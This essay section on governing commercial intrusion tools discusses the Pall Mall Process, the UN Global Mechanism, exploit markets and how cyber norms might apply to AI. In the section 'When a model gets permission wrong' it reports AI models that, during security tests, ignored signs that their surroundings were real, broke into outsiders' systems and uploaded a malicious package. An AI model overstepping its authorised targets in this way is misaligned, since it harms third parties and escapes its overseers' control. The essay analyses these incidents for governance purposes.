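Britain and France had launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024. They consulted governments, companies and civil society that autumn, while Shires's paper was coming out, and negotiated a voluntary code for states. They presented it in Paris on 3 and 4 April 2025, at a conference of 45 states and international organisations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). Twenty-one governments backed the code at once. The United States and three others had joined by the end of April, and Latvia and Belgium by October.

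*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), published by the UK government, does not mention Shires's paper, so similarities between them do not prove that the paper influenced the code. Both drew on a debate that was already years old.

| Shires's principle | Nearest provision in the code | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coherence across government | Align procurement, share information, set a process for handling vulnerabilities | Close |
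| 2. Separate the markets | Define legitimate use in security testing and research | Partial |
| 3. Stimulate permissioned intrusion | Train security professionals and reward responsible work | Partial |
| 4. No independent hacking by companies | Define who may buy, sell and use the tools | Weak |
| 5. Acknowledge intrusion | Prepare a national position on responsible use, "where relevant" | Partial |
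| 6. Anti-corruption, security governance, rule of law | Independent oversight, recorded decisions, remedies for victims | Close, except on corruption |
| 7. OECD and UN standards | UN norms and human rights law | Close on the UN, nothing on the OECD |
| 8. No non-commercial loopholes | None for tools that states develop themselves | Very weak |

The code protects security testing, as Shires wanted, but calls it legitimate, a word he had tried to do without. It also allows governments to use intrusion tools for "lawful, legitimate and necessary purposes". Negotiators may have had little choice but to use the word, which states could agree on because each could read it in its own way. The code does not clearly forbid private hacking on a state's behalf, so the United States could support it in 2025 and order its private hacking programme in 2026 without an obvious contradiction.

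Much of the wording is also cautious. Of the 47 practices listed, 17 are only to explore opportunities to do something, such as excluding irresponsible vendors from public contracts or requiring vendors to know their customers. In March 2026 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) to help the code's supporters with some of the details.

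On 11 November 2026 the process also produced guidelines for companies. Under these, firms that develop, sell or finance intrusion tools should vet customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Martin (2026) reported in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed them, though the 14 included the United States, Germany and Japan. Companies face no penalties for ignoring the guidelines. The governments that buy the tools and license their export are supposed to apply pressure, and some participants had complained in 2025 that Britain and France were restricting other states' access while championing their own spyware industries.

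Human rights groups had wanted more, including compulsory "kill switches" to disable a tool, according to Starks (2026) in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. Two months earlier, *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) had called for a binding and enforceable framework. Shires's objection to a moratorium, that states want the tools too much, also applies to a strict treaty. But it does not justify having no way to check whether governments are following the code they have already accepted. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries were taking steps at home but that "there isn't really a feedback or reporting mechanism".

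## 2025–2026: a permanent UN forum and the question of AI

The UN's second Open-Ended Working Group ended on 11 July 2025, when member states adopted its final report by consensus after four years of talks. They also agreed to replace the group with a permanent forum, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes as the first of its kind at the UN. The earlier groups were all temporary, so governments had to keep negotiating over what would come next. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the effort to end these repeated negotiations arguably as significant as the group's work on the norms.

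States left the norms almost unchanged. They reaffirmed the eleven from 2015, which RUSI's *UN Norms* describes as still the "high-water mark" of UN cyber negotiations. They also gave more emphasis to capacity building, which helps states that lack the staff and skills to protect their networks, but deferred a fund and a fellowship programme. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, they dropped or postponed several other proposals that lacked broad support, including one on disclosing vulnerabilities. As in every earlier round, they did not negotiate on espionage.

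### The Global Mechanism

The new forum is called the Global Mechanism, and every UN member can take part. It held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes a repeating five-year cycle. Delegates will meet in full session every year for four years and hold a review conference in the fifth. The conference can change the Mechanism's procedures but does not decide whether the Mechanism continues.

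Two smaller groups are supposed to do the detailed work. Australia and Egypt lead the group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on capacity building. Both are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. They are informal, so they can go into more technical detail than the full session, but they cannot make decisions.

A permanent forum can take up problems that nobody foresaw when states created it, and its delegates no longer need to negotiate over what will replace it. But EU Cyber Direct points out that the old groups produced agreed texts because time was running out, and the Mechanism has no such deadline. It also decides by consensus, which gives each state a veto. At the July session Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*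 (2026), a Russian account of the meeting. Other states think the existing norms are enough and want governments to implement them. Neither side can outvote the other, so early results will most likely be modest, such as turning a directory of national contacts into a working channel for emergencies.

A single state can block an outside organisation's accreditation to the forum without giving a reason, and objections kept out 50 of the first 92 applicants. Chatham House, Canada, Norway and Italy were among those who raised the matter in July, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. López consulted the objecting states, but they did not change their minds. The exclusions particularly hamper discussion of hacking tools, because companies and independent researchers find most of the flaws and see many of the attacks.

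The commentary in RUSI's *UN Norms* contains two suggestions for the Mechanism that bear on Shires's work. The first is a norm against placing malware on another country's infrastructure in peacetime for later use. This would only partly cover the intelligence agency in the water company example, because an agency that logs in with a stolen password may not need to leave malware behind. The second is for states to exchange information on the size of their cyber forces, their doctrines and, in general terms, their budgets, which is close to what Shires wanted them to publish under the fifth principle. Compliance with either would be hard to check, and the commentary describes outside verification as technically difficult and politically unacceptable.

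### Where AI fits at the UN

The working group had no mandate to deal with artificial intelligence. Its final report did note a need to keep AI systems and their training data secure, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute. By July 2026, states including France, Japan and Brazil were describing AI as a "force multiplier" that automates the search for vulnerabilities, speeds up attacks and lets people with fewer resources carry them out. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, asked the Mechanism to include AI-related security risks in its future work, as CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports.

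However, some delegations did not want to repeat discussions already under way elsewhere in the UN, mainly in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. López also co-chairs the Dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct sees this as a rare chance to connect cybersecurity and AI governance, but warns that the two sets of talks will remain separate without deliberate effort. For now, the Mechanism treats AI mainly as something that makes cyberattacks worse. If an AI model broke into a network without anyone intending it to, neither forum might address the case, because it would be a cyber incident to the victim and a failure of AI safety to the developer.

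### Cyber rules as a model for AI

Shires's published principles do not address AI. *Binding Hook*, the magazine Shires helps to edit, ran an essay prize on AI and cybersecurity with the Munich Security Conference, which honoured the winners in February 2025. Entrants had to say how AI would change cybersecurity and what European policymakers should do about it. The Munich Security Conference's *MSC announces AI-Cybersecurity Essay Prize Competition* lists the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* as chairs of the review board, and AI Center CTU's *Sebastian Garcia wins 5th place in AI Cybersecurity Essay Competition* identifies Google as the sponsor. The prize is evidence of the editors' interest in the question, but not of Shires's own views on it.

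Others have argued directly for applying cyber rules to AI. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) make the fullest case in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a Paris Peace Forum report for the AI summit held in Paris that February. They argue that AI is unlikely, at least in the short term, to change the basic nature of cyber risk. Attackers would have the same aims and targets and do the same kinds of damage, but they would work faster and more often, and more people would be able to join them. If so, governments can check whether existing cyber rules cover each AI-driven risk or could be adapted to it, and write new rules only for the severe risks that remain. The report offers a five-step method for doing this.

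Rice and Lindsey Curtet also think two decades of cyber diplomacy have produced practices worth copying. Rival states have built some trust through consensus, accepted that international law applies to their use of technology, and gradually let companies and civil society take part. The last of these looks weaker since the vetoes of 2026. They list slow progress, overlapping frameworks and poor enforcement among the drawbacks. Their contributors included Microsoft, Google Cloud and several security firms, and a survey that informed the report had only 50 respondents, mostly from Europe and North America. People who have spent their careers on cyber policy may also be inclined to think its lessons apply to other fields.

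Their premise has held up reasonably well for deliberate attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported that a China-linked group had used Claude for espionage with very little human input. An article in Just Security describes this case and another that began a month later, in which attackers used Claude to help steal large amounts of data from Mexican government agencies. Theft of government data is an old problem, and AI has not changed how well the existing rules apply to it. But Rice and Lindsey Curtet's report covers only "adversarial" uses of AI, and the 2026 cases that fit existing rules worst were malfunctions.

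A more basic objection is that cyber norms have not worked well enough to be worth copying. RUSI's commentary identifies the lack of accountability as their chief problem. Its example is a 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, which G20 leaders endorsed but which collapsed within months. The eleven norms also predate the current generation of AI and do not mention it. According to the commentary, serious talks have not happened because cyberattacks threaten no country's existence, whereas the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into decades of arms control. This obstacle may not apply to AI, because governments that came to see advanced AI as a threat on that scale would have a reason to negotiate that they have never had over hacking.

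### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), starts from a similar view of what motivates governments. They argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible under present conditions. The United States and China each want to win, other countries want access to the technology, and companies have far more money and expertise than the officials who might regulate them. They think it will probably take a crisis to change this. The Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks.

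They do not want a crisis, and they accept that one might produce bad rules or none. They advise governments to prepare by drafting treaties for use at short notice, agreeing in advance on which AI risks are unacceptable, and giving their AI security institutes formal powers for emergencies. The financial crisis supports this advice, since central banks and finance ministries already existed and could act within days.

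Their cyber example supports it less well. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of England's NHS trusts. Investigators later blamed a group linked to North Korea. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits, and in a footnote they attribute the UN norms to it, but UN experts had agreed those norms two years earlier. They also concede that WannaCry produced "minimal international governance", because no institution had the authority or a plan.

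So in cyberspace the rules came first and the crisis added little to them. But the norms may be weak because no crisis forced governments to strengthen them, and one case cannot show which reading is right. State-sponsored hacks also differ from the 2008 banking crisis, when every major economy was in trouble at once and wanted the same thing. After a hack, one government is the victim and another is the culprit, so they have little reason to write rules together. An AI accident that hurt several powers at once would look more like the banking crisis.

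### Separating customers

Shires did not design the principles for AI, so applying them to the events of 2026 is an extrapolation, and Shires may not agree with the results.

The second principle, on separating the markets for permissioned and unpermissioned intrusion, has a rough parallel in how Anthropic sells its most capable models. In April 2026 it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. By November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company was selling one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

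This arrangement overcomes the objection from the 2024 workshop that the markets could be separated only when the tools were used. A broker who sells an exploit loses control of it, but Anthropic keeps its model, so it can refuse a request or cut off a customer whose requests look like an attack on somebody else. In this respect, access to an AI model is easier to police than the trade in exploits.

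But Anthropic sorts customers by who they are, while Shires's distinction depends on whether the target has agreed. A security firm that qualifies for Mythos could still use it against a network whose owner has not agreed, or pass on any flaws it found. The arrangement also depends on one company's policy. Shires addressed the principles to states, and under them a government would have to require or at least encourage this kind of separation. A developer that releases its model for download gives up most of this control.

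Governments might also blur the line between defence and disruption themselves. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the United States promises to promote "agentic AI in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption", as quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Agentic AI means models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. This is a public admission that the United States intends to use AI to disrupt other people's networks, and Shires's fifth principle calls for roughly that kind of admission. But the strategy also puts defence and disruption into a single programme, and the second principle would keep them apart.

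### When a model gets permission wrong

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems belonging to outsiders during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

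Under Shires's test, these intrusions were clearly unpermissioned, because the owners, operators and users of the outside systems had not agreed to them. It doesn't matter that nobody meant any harm, or that the same actions would have been permissioned inside the simulation. The test has an advantage over asking whether the intrusions were legitimate or malicious, because it avoids an argument about what the testers and the models intended.

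The uploaded package is a little harder to judge by Shires's test, because a public repository invites people to upload software and anyone who installed the package would have done so voluntarily. But they would have agreed to install ordinary software, not to let a stranger into their computers. Any workable version of the test has to exclude permission obtained by deception.

The test helps much less in deciding what to do next. When a company hires human penetration testers, the contract lists the systems they may attack, and a tester who reaches someone else's server is supposed to notice and stop. Anthropic's models had, in effect, been told that they could attack anything they could reach. Shires's remedies, such as closer scrutiny of contracts and limits on what companies may do for governments, assume that a person has chosen the target, but no person chose the outside companies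 in this case. A rule for AI agents would have to cover the agent's mistakes as well as its instructions, for example by requiring testers to disconnect the internet and check that it is off, or by making the model confirm who owns a system before attacking it.

The UN norms fit even less well because the relevant ones cover only what a state knowingly does or allows, which leaves out a private company's accident. The Pall Mall guidelines at least apply to companies, but a firm that sells a general-purpose model may not consider itself a seller of intrusion tools.

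### Will the supply of flaws run out?

Shires assumed in 2024 that insecure software would keep supplying the market with flaws to exploit. That assumption could fail if AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them and manufacturers then fix them. But AI could also give every attacker cheap exploits.

Until recently, good exploits were scarce because they took experts months or years to produce. An exploit for an unknown browser flaw costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, according to a guest commentary for RUSI. The commentary also cites a finding by RAND, an American think tank, that such exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. AI systems now automate parts of this work. In March 2026 the security researcher Thomas Ptacek predicted that within months coding agents would "drastically alter both the practice and the economics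 of exploit development" (quoted in Willison 2026, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*).

Prices at the top of the market do not appear to have collapsed yet. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek reports that brokers pay up to $9 million for an exploit that breaks into a modern smartphone without any action by its owner, and that exploits for the Chrome and Safari browsers trade at $3 million. Vlcek argues that finding flaws has therefore not become a commodity, though some simpler work has become cheap. Vlcek's company sells an AI service that finds and fixes flaws, so it benefits if customers believe this. High prices could also mean that AI is helping manufacturers close the easy ways in, which would make the remaining ones more valuable. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined whether Mythos's abilities were overhyped and found that the model had become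 much better at exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was in practice at finding them.

On this evidence, Shires's assumption will probably hold for some years. Attackers can still use a flaw that a manufacturer has fixed against anyone who has not installed the patch, as WannaCry showed two months after Microsoft had issued one. Many organisations already install patches too slowly. In Skadden's *Mythos, Glasswing and the View From the UK GCHQ* (2026), a law firm's podcast with GCHQ's director of legal affairs and policy, the hosts discuss how the new tools shorten the time that organisations have for patching.

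The source of states' exploits may change sooner. Intelligence agencies that keep a flaw secret for their own use have counted on nobody else finding it for years. If a rival or a criminal can find the same flaw with a similar AI model, that assumption is less safe and the case for telling the manufacturer is stronger. An agency with a good enough model could also make its own exploits and stop buying them. Most of Shires's principles work through the market, by way of contracts, suppliers and export licences, so they would cover fewer exploits. The eighth principle, on tools that states build for themselves, would then matter more, although Shires was least sure how to put it into practice.
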